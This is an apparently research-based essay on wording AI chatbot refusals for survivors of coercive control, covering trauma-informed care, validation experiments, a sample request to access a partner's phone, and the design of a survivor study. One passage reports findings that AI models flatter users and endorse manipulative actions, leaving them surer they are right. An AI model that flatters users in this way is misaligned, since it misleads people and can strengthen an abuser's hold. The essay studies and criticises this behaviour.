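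Warning survivors about reporting duties may deter them from seeking help. Lippy and colleagues found that professionals' warnings about mandatory reporting often made it harder for survivors to get the support they wanted. Leaving out the warning would be worse, though, because a survivor might then set off a report she would have chosen to avoid. The chatbot could also get the details wrong, since reporting rules differ between states and professions. It can avoid making a promise it can't keep by suggesting that she ask the service about its reporting duties.

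The other problem is length, because survivors in the study by Prakash and colleagues often found long answers overwhelming. A fuller version of this reply, covering police, courts, children and immigration, would soon get too long. The chatbot could instead give the privacy warning, the answer and one phone number, then ask whether she wants to know what happens when she calls. That would keep the first reply short and let her decide how much more to read while her husband is out of the room.

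## Refusal wordings that may reduce felt invalidation

Hospitals, courts and benefits offices also refuse requests, sometimes from people who have lived through abuse. Many services now follow the principles of trauma-informed care, which aim to avoid repeating what harmed people. These principles suggest what a better refusal would contain, but they don't include sample refusals. Experiments comparing sympathetic and dismissive replies are more specific, though the participants were talking about stress or anger and hadn't just had a request refused.

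### Trauma-informed care

The best-known version comes from a US government agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, or SAMHSA (2014). The agency consulted researchers, practitioners and trauma survivors, and settled on six principles:

- **Safety:** people feel physically and psychologically safe, by their own definition of safety.
- **Trustworthiness and transparency:** the organisation makes its decisions openly.
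- **Peer support:** people can meet others who have lived through trauma.
- **Collaboration and mutuality:** staff share power and decisions with the people they serve.
- **Empowerment, voice and choice:** people set their own goals, and staff help them instead of controlling them.
- **Cultural, historical and gender issues:** staff set aside stereotypes and respond to people's backgrounds.

SAMHSA also recommends "universal precautions", which means treating everyone as someone who may have experienced trauma. This suits a chatbot, because it rarely has a user's history and asking for it would be intrusive.

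Computer scientists have adapted the principles to technology as trauma-informed computing. Under this approach, a system should behave predictably, let people correct mistakes and give them enough information to make their own choices. Designers also shouldn't try to diagnose trauma or encourage users to disclose it. In a refusal, transparency would mean telling the user that the chatbot is declining and why, and choice would mean offering more than one next step.

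SAMHSA's principles don't specify which requests to refuse. If a user wants to read someone else's messages, for example, respecting the user's choice could endanger the other person. The principles don't specify wording either, since SAMHSA presents them as something to adapt to each setting, not as a list of procedures.

Services have adopted trauma-informed care faster than researchers have tested it. *Trauma-Informed Care* (Nguyen-Feng, Behrens and Butler, 2025) summarises a systematic review conducted for a US agency. The review found only 12 eligible studies, most of which involved staff training that ranged from one two-hour session to a year of sessions. All 12 had a high risk of bias, and the evidence was too weak to support a conclusion about any outcome, good or bad.

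A meta-analysis of 13 randomised trials, *Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs* (2025), is much more favourable. The average effect was 0.72 standard deviations, so if outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person in a programme did better than about 76% of people in the comparison groups.

The two reviews probably counted different things as trauma-informed care, which has no agreed definition. A programme can include therapy, peer groups and new staff policies, but a chatbot declining a request can copy only the way staff talk to people. Even if the larger estimate is right, it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from wording.

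*How survivors of intimate partner violence experience trauma-informed care* (Ross, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people affected by partner violence, a group closer to those with histories of coercive control, described trauma-informed programmes. Satisfaction was associated with feelings of safety, trust, support and empowerment. One participant said that feeling it was "ok for me to feel afraid or angry" helped to validate her feelings.

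A programme needed to follow only one of the six principles to be included in this review. Fourteen of the 20 studies involved safety, but only five involved transparency, the principle most relevant to an unexplained limit. The review also left out quantitative results and anything published after June 2022. The review is reasonable evidence that survivors value these qualities in a service, but it can't show that a service without them would have done worse.

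### Experiments on validation

Testing whether wording itself makes a difference requires assigning responses at random. In 2011, the psychologists Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti randomly assigned undergraduates working on stressful maths problems to receive either validating feedback, which treated their reactions as understandable, or invalidating feedback. According to a summary by Kuo and colleagues, negative mood, heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) all rose in the invalidated students. In the validated students, mood didn't change significantly, heart rate fell, and skin conductance rose less steeply.

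This experiment can't show whether validation helped or invalidation hurt, because every student got one or the other. Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues therefore added a group that got no feedback in *The Power of Invalidating Communication*. They gave 90 volunteers three rounds of mental arithmetic that nobody could finish in time. After each round, two of the groups told an experimenter how they felt, and the experimenter responded for about two minutes using prepared statements. These were validating for one group ("lots of people have said that they felt that way") and invalidating for the other ("you shouldn't be as stressed/frustrated as this"). The third group typed their feelings into an online form and got no reply.

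| Feedback | Felt understood and accepted (1 to 5) | Felt safe (1 to 4) | Would not take part again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating | 4.75 | 3.83 | 1 person |
| None | 4.18 | 3.77 | 1 person |
| Invalidating | 2.26 | 3.27 | 8 people |

Validated people felt more understood than people who got no feedback, but they didn't feel significantly safer, and their mood and heart rate were no better. Invalidated people felt less safe than both other groups, and their heart rates rose relative to the others' as the session went on. The paper's discussion also describes their mood as worse than both groups', but the results show a significant difference only from the validated group.

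Greville-Harris and colleagues conclude that avoiding invalidation may matter more than adding validation, which fits the research on disclosures of abuse. For a chatbot, this suggests removing blame and doubt from a refusal before trying to make it warmer.

The conclusion may not apply fully to refusals, though. "I can't help with that" is a rejection, unlike silence after someone types into a form and expects no reply. A kind sentence might do more good after a rejection than it did after a maths test. The researchers also excluded anyone who had ever had a psychological disorder, which would rule out many survivors, and the average participant was about 22.

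Other experiments used feelings that mattered more to the participants. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* describes one in which people spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time they had been intensely angry, sometimes with an unfaithful partner. They then described it to a researcher, who either validated their anger with comments like "Of course you'd be angry about that" or questioned it with comments like "Why would that make you so angry?" Validation helped sustain people's positive feelings, which had fallen while they were remembering the event.

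There is also some evidence that validation reduces reactance. In a study reported by The Psychologist, people read supportive messages from an imaginary friend. When the messages acknowledged their feelings, participants felt less pressured, less angry and less inclined to argue. Most were white and in their first marriage, and a real friend's message might have affected them differently.

Validation may not work equally well for every emotion. In the Toronto experiment by Kuo and colleagues, students who struggled to manage their emotions benefited more than others from learning that most people shared their shame or sadness, but less than others when the emotion was fear. If this is right, "it makes sense that you're scared" might help a frightened survivor less than practical help would. The finding is tentative because each emotion group had only about 35 to 45 students and the researchers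 didn't correct for the number of tests they ran.

### A message that a victim or an abuser could send

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "My partner controls who I see and what I spend, then says I'm imagining it. How do I get into their phone so I can prove it?"

The sender may be a survivor whose partner has denied everything for years. Proof could persuade the police, or the survivor, who may have started to wonder whether the partner is right. But an abuser could send the same words. He might be lying to get the instructions, or sincerely believe that a woman who won't account for her evenings is controlling him. Bella's former partner presented himself to the courts as her victim.

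Asking questions would help the chatbot find out what the proof is for, but not whether the story is true. The abuser can answer questions too, and may sound calmer than a frightened victim. A chatbot that judged users by how coherent they sounded would make the same mistake officers can make.

A limit on phone access is therefore defensible even if most people who send this message are telling the truth. Instructions for getting into a partner's phone would let an abuser read her messages, track her location and perhaps discover her plans to leave. The chatbot can't take the instructions back if the user turns out to be the abuser.

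Refusing may also protect a genuine victim. Phones and online accounts often alert their owners to a new login or a failed attempt, and a controlling partner who finds out may retaliate. Getting into the partner's phone may be illegal too. In England and Wales, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access someone else's device knowing you don't have permission, and it contains no exception for collecting proof of abuse. The partner could report the survivor to the police, or tell a family court that the survivor was the one doing the monitoring.

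The limit may still keep a survivor from evidence that exists only on the partner's phone, such as messages in which he asks a friend to follow her. A survivor who knows the passcode may correctly judge that a quick look is safe. General instructions are also easy to find elsewhere, so a refusal won't stop a determined abuser. These are good reasons to offer as much other help as possible, but they don't outweigh the danger of giving an abuser access, especially since a survivor often already has useful evidence, such as threatening messages he sent her or bank statements that can show she had no money of her own.

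### Six replies

All the replies below withhold instructions for getting into the phone. They are invented.

| Way of declining | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't help with that." |
| Rule-citing | "My guidelines don't allow me to help with accessing another person's device." |
| Moralising | "Going through a partner's phone is a betrayal of their trust. Ask yourself why you feel the need to spy on them." |
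| Vague partial answer | "Phones have various security features that protect people's information. It can help to keep track of your concerns and communicate openly." |
| Hotline only | "If you are experiencing domestic abuse, call 1-800-799-7233." |
| Limit, reason, help and choice | "Being controlled and then told you're imagining it would leave most people wanting proof. I won't help with getting into your partner's phone, because secretly opening someone's phone can be illegal and can put people in danger. There are safer ways to show what's happening. You could save messages your partner has sent you, keep bank statements and write down incidents with dates, as long as you store it all somewhere your partner can't get to. I can help you start a record, or we can talk through what's been going on. Which would you prefer?" |

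They differ in what a user might reasonably conclude from them.

| Way of declining | Does it believe me? | Did I do something wrong? | What can I do now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rule-citing | Unclear | Perhaps, since I ran into a rule | Ask about something else |
| Moralising | No, or it doesn't care | Yes | Trust my partner |
| Vague partial answer | Unclear | No | Talk to my partner, perhaps |
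| Hotline only | It might | No | Make a phone call |
| Limit, reason, help and choice | It takes me seriously | No, the problem is opening the phone | Start a record, talk, or do neither |

The bare refusal contains no accusation, but a survivor who is used to being blamed may still assume they are at fault. This link to self-blame is a prediction from trauma research, and the evidence that people dislike refusals without reasons comes from general samples. Citing a rule shows the user that the obstacle is a policy about devices but doesn't explain the policy's purpose, so a survivor who has lived under arbitrary rules may see it as another arbitrary rule.

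The moralising reply has the most evidence against it. It resembles the invalidating statements that Greville-Harris and colleagues used, because it treats the user's reaction as the problem. It also fails to address the coercive control and supports the partner, who has already told the user that they are imagining things. If the sender is an abuser, the reply has little advantage over a plain refusal, because a chatbot's disapproval is unlikely to stop a man from searching his partner's phone.

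Zheng and colleagues' participants would probably have found the vague answer the least disturbing of the first four, since they preferred partial compliance to open refusals. But the vagueness is dangerous here because the user doesn't learn that getting into the phone carries risks, and may go ahead by guessing the passcode. The advice to "communicate openly" could also lead a survivor to confront a partner who punishes complaints.

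A reply that gives only the hotline number at least gives the user someone to contact, and a domestic abuse advocate could help with evidence. But the word "if" leaves open whether there is any abuse, and the reply doesn't address the question about proof.

Some parts of the last reply have more support than others. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, giving a reason raised people's satisfaction with occasional refusals. Keeping the reason about the act also avoids the blame in the moralising reply, and "I won't" is more honest here than "I can't". Offering something useful fits people's general preference for some help over none. The support for offering a choice comes mainly from SAMHSA's principles and interviews with survivors. The sympathetic opening has the weakest support, since validation was barely better than no feedback in the experiment that compared them.

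Nobody has tested this reply as a whole. At about 100 words, it may overwhelm some survivors, and it still lacks a privacy warning for users whose partners read their phones. An abuser could also use the advice on keeping records to build a false case against his partner. But the advice wouldn't help him read her messages, because a diary contains only what he already knows or invents.

### The costs of warmth

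A chatbot that tries to make users feel believed may end up agreeing with things it can't know. Sympathetic replies can do three different things that are easy to run together. In the phone example, they would be:

- **Acknowledging a feeling:** "It sounds exhausting to have someone question your memory."
- **Endorsing a claim:** "Your partner is abusing you."
- **Granting a request:** "Here's how to get into the phone."

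A chatbot can acknowledge that the user is exhausted without deciding whether the partner is abusive, and it can accept the user's account and still decline to help with the phone. A survivor who understands this need not take the refusal as disbelief.

Separating feelings from claims is harder in practice. In the Ohio State University experiment, one of the validating phrases was "I hear what you're saying and I understand you feel angry", which acknowledges only that the person is angry. "Of course you'd be angry about that" also accepts that the event happened. This was harmless in a laboratory, where nobody was going to act on the researcher's opinion of a participant's roommate. What a chatbot says about a user's partner may have consequences for the partner, who isn't there to give their side.

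A chatbot can express uncertainty about a user's account as a limit on its own knowledge by saying "I only know what you've told me". A condition such as "if what you say is true" questions the user's honesty, and survivors may have already heard it from the police. The chatbot can also describe the behaviour in general terms. "Controlling what a partner spends and who they see is a form of abuse" is true whoever reads it. An abuser might recognise himself in that sentence, though he is more likely to apply it to his partner.

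Some chatbots for survivors have been given instructions that rule out this kind of caution. *Empathy, bias, and data responsibility* (2025) compares ChatGPT, a small Llama model and AinoAid in simulated conversations about gender-based violence, drawing on interviews with 30 women in Spain. The researchers told ChatGPT and Llama to offer "unconditional support" and never to "minimize or discredit the recounted experience". A spring 2024 version of ChatGPT gave the most empathetic replies. Unconditional support is good for a woman whose account is true, but an abuser posing as a victim would receive it too. None of the three systems addressed privacy adequately without prompting, so a warm reply can still omit a warning the user needs.

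There is evidence for the danger of encouraging the wrong person. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, those who got flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better.

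Greater certainty could help an abuser control his partner. He could show her the conversation as proof that even a computer thinks she is the problem. The same effect might be welcome for a survivor who has spent years doubting herself and trying to repair a relationship that was harming her. Cheng and colleagues didn't separate these cases, and a chatbot with one side of the story can't reliably do so either. It's safer to help users judge for themselves, for instance by helping them write down what happened and when, than to judge the partner for them.

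Empathy can also sound scripted. A user who gets the same sympathetic sentence after three different refusals may decide that the chatbot isn't paying attention and take the sympathy as another dismissal. Reassurance from a person can also feel dismissive. Greville-Harris and colleagues describe patients who felt that nobody had taken their problem seriously after a doctor reassured them that they had no underlying disease.

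Prepared wording can still make people feel understood. In the arithmetic study, the experimenters validated each person three times with statements chosen from a small collection, and participants rated them near the top of the scale for understanding. However, the experimenters were talking face to face and could pick a statement that fitted what the person had just said. A chatbot can do something similar by mentioning a detail from the message, such as the partner's claim that the user is imagining things.

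A chatbot can't honestly use every statement that worked for the experimenters. One was "I felt exactly the same way when I did the task", which is a simple way for a person who has done the task to show understanding. It would be false coming from a chatbot, and a survivor who has spent years with a liar has good reason to distrust the rest of a reply that contains it.

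## Testing refusals with survivors

No published study appears to compare how survivors of coercive control and other people react when an AI declines a request. Searches of preprints, medical journals and the wider web in December 2026 found only related work. The closest, the survey of 114 survivors by Prakash and colleagues, had no comparison group and didn't involve refusals. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a 2026 review, describes chatbots and phone apps for survivors in many countries, but the studies it covers are mainly about usability, privacy and access to services. Li and colleagues, who counted how often chatbots blame the user, call for user studies on whether different styles of refusal affect trust or shame.

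Meanwhile, developers have to choose how to word refusals. They can rely on their own judgement, public ratings, AI models that simulate users, or experts who score replies. These are all easier than a study with survivors, but they leave out survivors' own reactions.

### Developers' judgement and public ratings

Tang and colleagues note that AI labs and product teams usually design refusals with little input from the people who receive them. A developer can check that a reply follows company policy, but knows which rule the system applied and that nobody meant the reply as an accusation, while the user has to guess both. Clinical experience may not solve this problem, since the professionals in that study rated refusals slightly more favourably than users did, although the difference may be due to chance.

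Public ratings show what most people prefer, which can hide harm to a minority. Suppose survivors make up a tenth of a sample, and a new wording makes them feel 0.5 standard deviations worse and everyone else 0.1 standard deviations better. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the new wording scores slightly better overall.

A study that asks participants about their histories would need a large sample to show whether survivors react differently to refusals. Nahar and colleagues could test whether need for closure changed people's reactions because everyone has some level of it. But they divided 599 people into five groups of about 120, so if a tenth were survivors, each group would have included only about twelve of them.

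### Simulated users

Using an AI model to play a survivor costs very little, and no real survivor has to read an upsetting reply. But researchers have recently compared simulated users with real ones and found differences that are especially problematic for a study of refusals.

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations to study how people respond when a chatbot opposes them, and asked AI models to write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged a position they had stated and 8.2% of replies that endorsed one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back after 27.1% of each kind.

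Luna's reaction depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back against 49% of the challenges that another AI model judged incorrect and 21% of those it judged correct, compared with 24% and 19% for real users. In one conversation, a real user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and repeated the argument after the chatbot agreed. Luna, playing that user, instead explained why the argument was wrong. A simulated survivor who reacted like this might accept a humiliating refusal because every statement in it was true.

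Some other models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements at least as sharply as real users did, but it pushed back after 43% of challenges, about twice the rate for real users. Huang concludes that researchers should check each simulator separately. To check one that plays survivors, they would need data on real survivors' reactions, which the simulation was supposed to replace.

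Simulated users also tend to stay in a conversation when real people would leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) analysed 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Customers who didn't buy showed resistance in 25.1% of the sampled messages, compared with only 13.5% for their simulated versions. The real customers tended to say "not now" and stop, whereas the simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the model that it could lose interest hardly helped, because it then made the eventual buyers too reluctant. Testing refusals on simulated survivors could therefore miss those who quietly give up, who are among the people researchers most need to count.

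Testers also need to know whether a refusal makes people disclose less. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare four AI models, and used GPT-4o to simulate each person. The simulated users volunteered more about themselves than the real ones (3.9 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale). They ranked the models in nearly the same order overall, so a simulation might correctly predict that most people dislike a moralising refusal. But even when GPT-4o judged a fixed set of conversations, it picked an individual's favourite model only 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Real people's conversations varied most when they were about emotional wellbeing, while the simulated ones were all rather alike.

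GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues expect more advanced methods to do better, but more capable models don't necessarily simulate users more realistically. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks and found that capability didn't reliably predict realism. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive ratings than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found sizeable errors even when the simulated users stood in for Americans, whom one might expect AI models to imitate best.

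A study of survivors also has to measure accurately how they differ from other people. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) reports that AI models invented some differences between groups, such as age and gender groups, and flattened others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites research that also found flattening, with 3,200 participants from 16 identity groups. So if simulated survivors reacted like everyone else, or very differently, researchers couldn't tell whether the result reflected real survivors or the model.

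*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with simulated experiments. Changing what a simulated user reads can also change the kind of person the model simulates. For instance, a model given a scolding refusal might start to simulate someone who deserved it. In an experiment with real people, random assignment ensures that similar people read each reply.

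Simulating survivors may also be disrespectful. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide to research methods, warns that simulating trauma responses without survivors' input can trivialise what they went through. A better use of simulated users is to look for faults in a study before anyone takes part. For example, researchers could have them send the study's chatbot hundreds of follow-up messages to check whether it ever explains how to get into a phone.

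### Expert coders

Experts can judge what a reply contains, but they don't always agree. Tabassum and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among the three coders of their 250 chatbot replies. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| What the coders judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
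|---|---|
| Whether the reply gave useful support information | 0.70 |
| Empathy | 0.63 |
| Voice and choice | 0.36 |
| Bias, including victim-blaming | 0.30 |
| Whether the advice took account of risks | 0.27 |

For voice and choice, the coders disagreed 64% as much as they would have by chance, which gives an agreement score of 0.36. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The low score for bias is less worrying because nearly every reply got the same label, which makes chance agreement high. On another measure that handles this better, the coders scored 0.96.

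The coders discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label, but another team might settle on a different one. All three were familiar with victim advocacy and had helped refine the scoring rules, so lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the disagreement. People may differ about when a list of options feels like a choice. Even if experts agreed perfectly about a reply, a survivor might see it differently. Coders could still check that each reply in an experiment has the intended features.

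### Six replies with the same limit

A direct test could use the six replies to the request for help getting into a partner's phone. Before finalising the replies, researchers should pay about ten survivors and advocates to help design the study. This panel could rewrite anything that sounds false and veto any reply that seems too hurtful to show. The moralising reply is an obvious candidate for a veto, since developers already have good reasons not to use it. Vogt and colleagues also interviewed survivors before testing the AinoAid chatbot.

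The panel could change a reply's tone, reason and offers of help, but not what it refuses. Every version, and every answer to a follow-up message, must withhold instructions for getting into the phone. Otherwise, a reply might score well because it revealed more, and a developer who adopted it would be helping abusers too. Scripted replies would be safer than a live model, and two people who don't know the hypotheses should check that every reply withholds the same information.

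Each participant would read three replies in random order: the bare refusal, the fullest reply (with a limit, a reason, help and a choice) and one of the other four. Researchers would mainly compare the bare refusal with the fullest reply. If the fullest reply did better, they wouldn't know whether people liked its sympathy, its reason or its advice on keeping records. A follow-up experiment could remove one part at a time.

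Participants would also read two everyday exchanges. In one, the chatbot gives a bare refusal to a request for song lyrics, and in the other it recommends a film to someone who asks for one. If survivors react worse than other people only to the phone exchange, its subject may explain the difference. If they also react worse to the refusal about lyrics, but not to the film recommendation, that would strengthen the argument that refusals themselves resemble control.

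### Survivors and a comparison group

Researchers need a questionnaire that identifies coercive control rather than just counting violent incidents. Even national surveys have struggled with this. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) replaced its domestic abuse questions in April 2025, partly because the old ones left out controlling or coercive behaviour. The charity Women's Aid then objected that the ONS had published figures on how common certain behaviours were, but not on their impact.

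The Coercive-Composite Abuse Scale (C-CAS) is a good starting point. *Validation of the Coercive-Composite Abuse Scale (C-CAS) in an Australian sample* describes how researchers developed it from existing scales, using data from 854 women and feedback from five survivors and eight experts. Its 30 questions cover psychological control, sexual and reproductive coercion, severe coercive control and threats made through technology. Answers within each of these groups of questions were fairly consistent (Cronbach's alpha from 0.75 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum). Women who had experienced severe combinations of abuse were more afraid of their partners, which supports the scale's validity. Its developers want further tests with more diverse samples.

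The C-CAS may miss some experiences that matter for refusals. In *Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale*, McLindon, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested 31 questions on 765 Australian women and kept 20. They dropped a question about whether a partner "expected me to follow certain rules" for statistical reasons. They also dropped one about threats to use the legal system, which they had added after a pilot with ten women who had experienced psychological abuse. A question that fits poorly with the rest of a scale can still describe something important, as the legal question would for Bella, whose former husband kept taking her to court.

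A study of refusals should restore the question about rules. Researchers could also ask, as McLindon and colleagues did, how scared and how controlled each behaviour had made the woman feel. Their scale includes a question on whether a partner told her she had imagined things or denied his own behaviour. The question barely fitted the scale statistically, but they kept it because most women who had experienced this behaviour felt controlled by it.

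One alternative is the Controlling Behaviours Scale, used in *Coercive Control and Intimate Partner Violence*. Its 24 questions measure control separately from violence and had high internal consistency (alpha 0.93). *Psychometric Properties of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale* used a longer checklist that also covers blaming the victim and minimising the abuse, both of which a bad refusal might resemble.

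The first study should probably recruit women, because the C-CAS has been tested only with them. A second study should follow soon and include men, who also experience coercive control. Adapting the questions for other groups takes more than changing pronouns. *Measuring Intimate Partner Violence in Sexual and Gender Minority Populations* (2026) points out that researchers developed many of this field's measures with heterosexual people in mind.

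The comparison group should have levels of distress similar to the survivors'. Lohmann and colleagues found that coercive control is associated with more symptoms of PTSD and depression, and people with these symptoms might react badly to a refusal whatever caused the symptoms. Researchers could measure PTSD and complex PTSD with the International Trauma Questionnaire, which Marylène Cloitre and colleagues tested on community and clinical samples in 2018. For depression, they could use the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire that leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts. This suits an anonymous online study, where researchers couldn't follow up with participants who reported such thoughts.

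If coercive control makes refusals hurt by causing PTSD, a comparison group with equally severe PTSD will hide part of the effect. A study could therefore add a third group of women with no history of coercive control and ordinary levels of distress. If survivors differed from this group but not from the matched one, distress would be a better explanation than anything specific to control.

Researchers should ask about abuse at least a week before participants read the replies, so that the questions don't affect their reactions. They should also ask survivors how long ago they left, because someone still living with an abuser may react differently.

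### Feelings and behaviour

The study would mainly measure how invalidated participants felt. Melissa Zielinski and Jennifer Veilleux's Perceived Invalidation of Emotion Scale (2018) has ten questions about whether people in general dismiss one's emotions. It could show whether participants already felt dismissed before the study, but it can't measure their reaction to a single reply. The panel would help write new questions for that, such as whether the reply "made me feel I was wrong to ask" or "doubted what I said".

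A pilot with a few hundred members of the public should check that the new questions produce consistent answers and measure something different from frustration and from reactance, for which researchers already have a standard set of questions. Participants could also explain their ratings in their own words. People should code these explanations, or at least check any coding done by an AI model, because the models Zhu and colleagues used often refused to process survivors' accounts of violence.

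Participants should rate the vague partial answer twice, once after reading it and again after learning that the chatbot had deliberately held something back. For every reply, researchers should also ask participants whether the chatbot had declined and whether getting into the phone could be risky. A reply that makes people feel better but leaves them unaware of the danger shouldn't be judged the best.

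Behaviour would show whether these feelings matter. After the first reply, participants could write another message or move on, and they would get the same payment either way. Researchers would record:

- whether they wrote back
- how many new details about the situation they gave
- whether they opened a page of support services, which would appear in the same place beside every reply

A participant who moves on may have given up or found what she needed, so researchers should analyse moving on together with use of the support page. Only the first reply can be tested in isolation, because later behaviour could be a response to everything the participant has read.

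### How many people the study needs

Studies usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. These percentages correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on a bell curve, and sample-size formulas use the square of their sum: (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85. Effects are measured in standard deviations, so if ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of 0.4 is 0.6 points.

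Researchers who only want to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the felt invalidation caused by two replies need 4 × 7.85 / 0.4² ≈ 196 people, or 98 per reply, if each person reads one reply.

Finding out whether survivors differ from other people is much harder. Suppose the better reply reduces felt invalidation by 0.4 for the comparison group and by 0.6 for survivors. The researchers now have to detect the difference of 0.2. Halving the effect multiplies the required sample by four. Comparing four averages (two replies in each of two groups) instead of two multiplies it by four again.

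| What the study tests | Calculation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.4 between two replies, one reply each | 4 × 7.85 / 0.4² | 196 |
| A difference of 0.2 between survivors and others, one reply each | 16 × 7.85 / 0.2² | 3,140 |
| The same difference of 0.2, both replies each | 4 × 7.85 × 2(1 − 0.5) / 0.2² | 785 |

The design in the last row needs far fewer people because each person rates both replies. Someone who rates harshly will do so both times, and her harshness cancels out when researchers subtract one rating from the other. The 0.5 is the assumed correlation between a person's two ratings. If it were only 0.3, the study would need about 1,100 people, so the pilot should estimate the correlation.

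Reading several replies also makes the differences between them more obvious, which could exaggerate people's reactions. Researchers could check this by analysing only reactions to the first reply each person read, though they could then reliably detect only a much larger difference between the groups.

A study needs slightly more people if it is also meant to show that there is no meaningful difference. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, so researchers have to show that any difference is too small to matter. If they set that threshold at 0.2, they need 4 × 8.56 / 0.2² ≈ 856 people for an 80% chance of showing this when the true difference is zero, assuming the same correlation. The 8.56 comes from the two one-sided tests this method uses. If one in ten people dropped out, they would need to recruit about 950, half of them survivors, plus about 475 more for the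 optional third group. If one woman in ten on a survey panel qualified as a survivor, they would have to screen about 4,750 women to find 475 survivors.

About 214 people would read each of the other four replies. This is plenty for comparing wordings overall, but the study could reliably detect a difference between survivors and other people only if that difference were about 0.38 or more. Researchers should therefore treat comparisons between the two groups as exploratory.

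### Protecting the people who take part

Asking people about trauma seems to be less harmful than many ethics committees fear. In 2015, Anna Jaffe and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 70 samples with nearly 74,000 participants. Trauma research caused some immediate distress, but it wasn't extreme, and people generally found taking part positive and didn't regret it. This supports asking survivors about their histories. It is weaker support for showing them dismissive replies, because most of those studies didn't do that. An average can also hide a few people who were badly upset.

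Participants should know in advance that some replies may feel dismissive. Afterwards, researchers should explain that the replies were scripted and were not a judgment of anyone, and give everyone the safety advice from the most complete reply. McLindon and colleagues built self-care prompts and support information into their survey. An independent monitor should be able to stop the study if more people than expected report serious distress.

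Participants are in more danger from a partner who monitors their phone than from reading an upsetting sentence. The invitation should have a neutral title and not mention abuse. The opening page should advise people to use a device nobody else checks, in wording that would look ordinary in any survey about personal opinions. Every page needs a button that immediately switches to something harmless, such as a weather forecast. Researchers must explain that this button doesn't erase the browser history or stop spyware from recording the screen.

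A sensible first group would be women who have left the relationship and feel safe. This excludes some of the people who might benefit most from a better refusal, and their reactions may differ. Once the first group has taken part without serious problems, the panel and an ethics committee could consider including women still living with an abuser.

Payment can also reveal to an abuser that someone is taking part. A woman whose husband reads her bank statements may have to explain a deposit from a university's domestic abuse project, so she needs a choice of payment methods and a neutral description on the statement. Tang and colleagues paid $5 for a survey and $60 for an interview of up to an hour. Paying too little would exploit people's time, but a large sum could pressure a woman with no money of her own to take part. Anyone who stops early should receive the full amount.

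Participants should be able to withdraw their answers later without giving their names. Researchers often supply a code for this, but a saved code could reveal that someone took part. A word that each participant chooses and can remember would be safer.

### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

Researchers should publish their predictions and analysis before collecting data. The key number is how much more the fullest reply, compared with the bare refusal, reduces felt invalidation among survivors than in the matched group. With 856 people, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.13 either side of the estimate, and the 90% interval used to show that a difference is negligible would extend about 0.11.

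| Result | What it would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% interval is entirely above zero | History matters, and survivors gain more from the fullest reply | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) |
| The 95% interval is entirely below zero | History matters, and survivors gain less from it, or dislike it | −0.25 (−0.38 to −0.12) |
| The 90% interval is entirely between −0.2 and 0.2 | History makes too little difference to affect the choice between these replies | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) |
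| None of these | The study hasn't settled the question | 0.11 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.24) |

A history of coercive control could also matter without affecting the choice of wording. If survivors found both replies more invalidating than the comparison group did, and by the same amount, the extra benefit would be zero. Developers would then have a reason to refuse less often, but no reason to word refusals differently for survivors. The film recommendation would show whether survivors gave every reply a worse rating.

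Researchers should conclude that one wording serves everyone only if it beats the bare refusal by at least 0.2 in both groups. It should also leave people at least as aware of the risks of getting into the phone and at least as likely to look at the support page. A wording can pass this test even if survivors benefit more from it than other people do.

The results would be difficult to apply if survivors felt better after one reply and other people felt better after another. Since a chatbot rarely knows which group a user belongs to, developers could use the wording that does the least harm to the group that reacts worse to it, or let every user choose between brief and fuller refusals in the settings. With that setting, the user in Tang and colleagues' interviews who came to prefer hard refusals could have them without telling anyone why.
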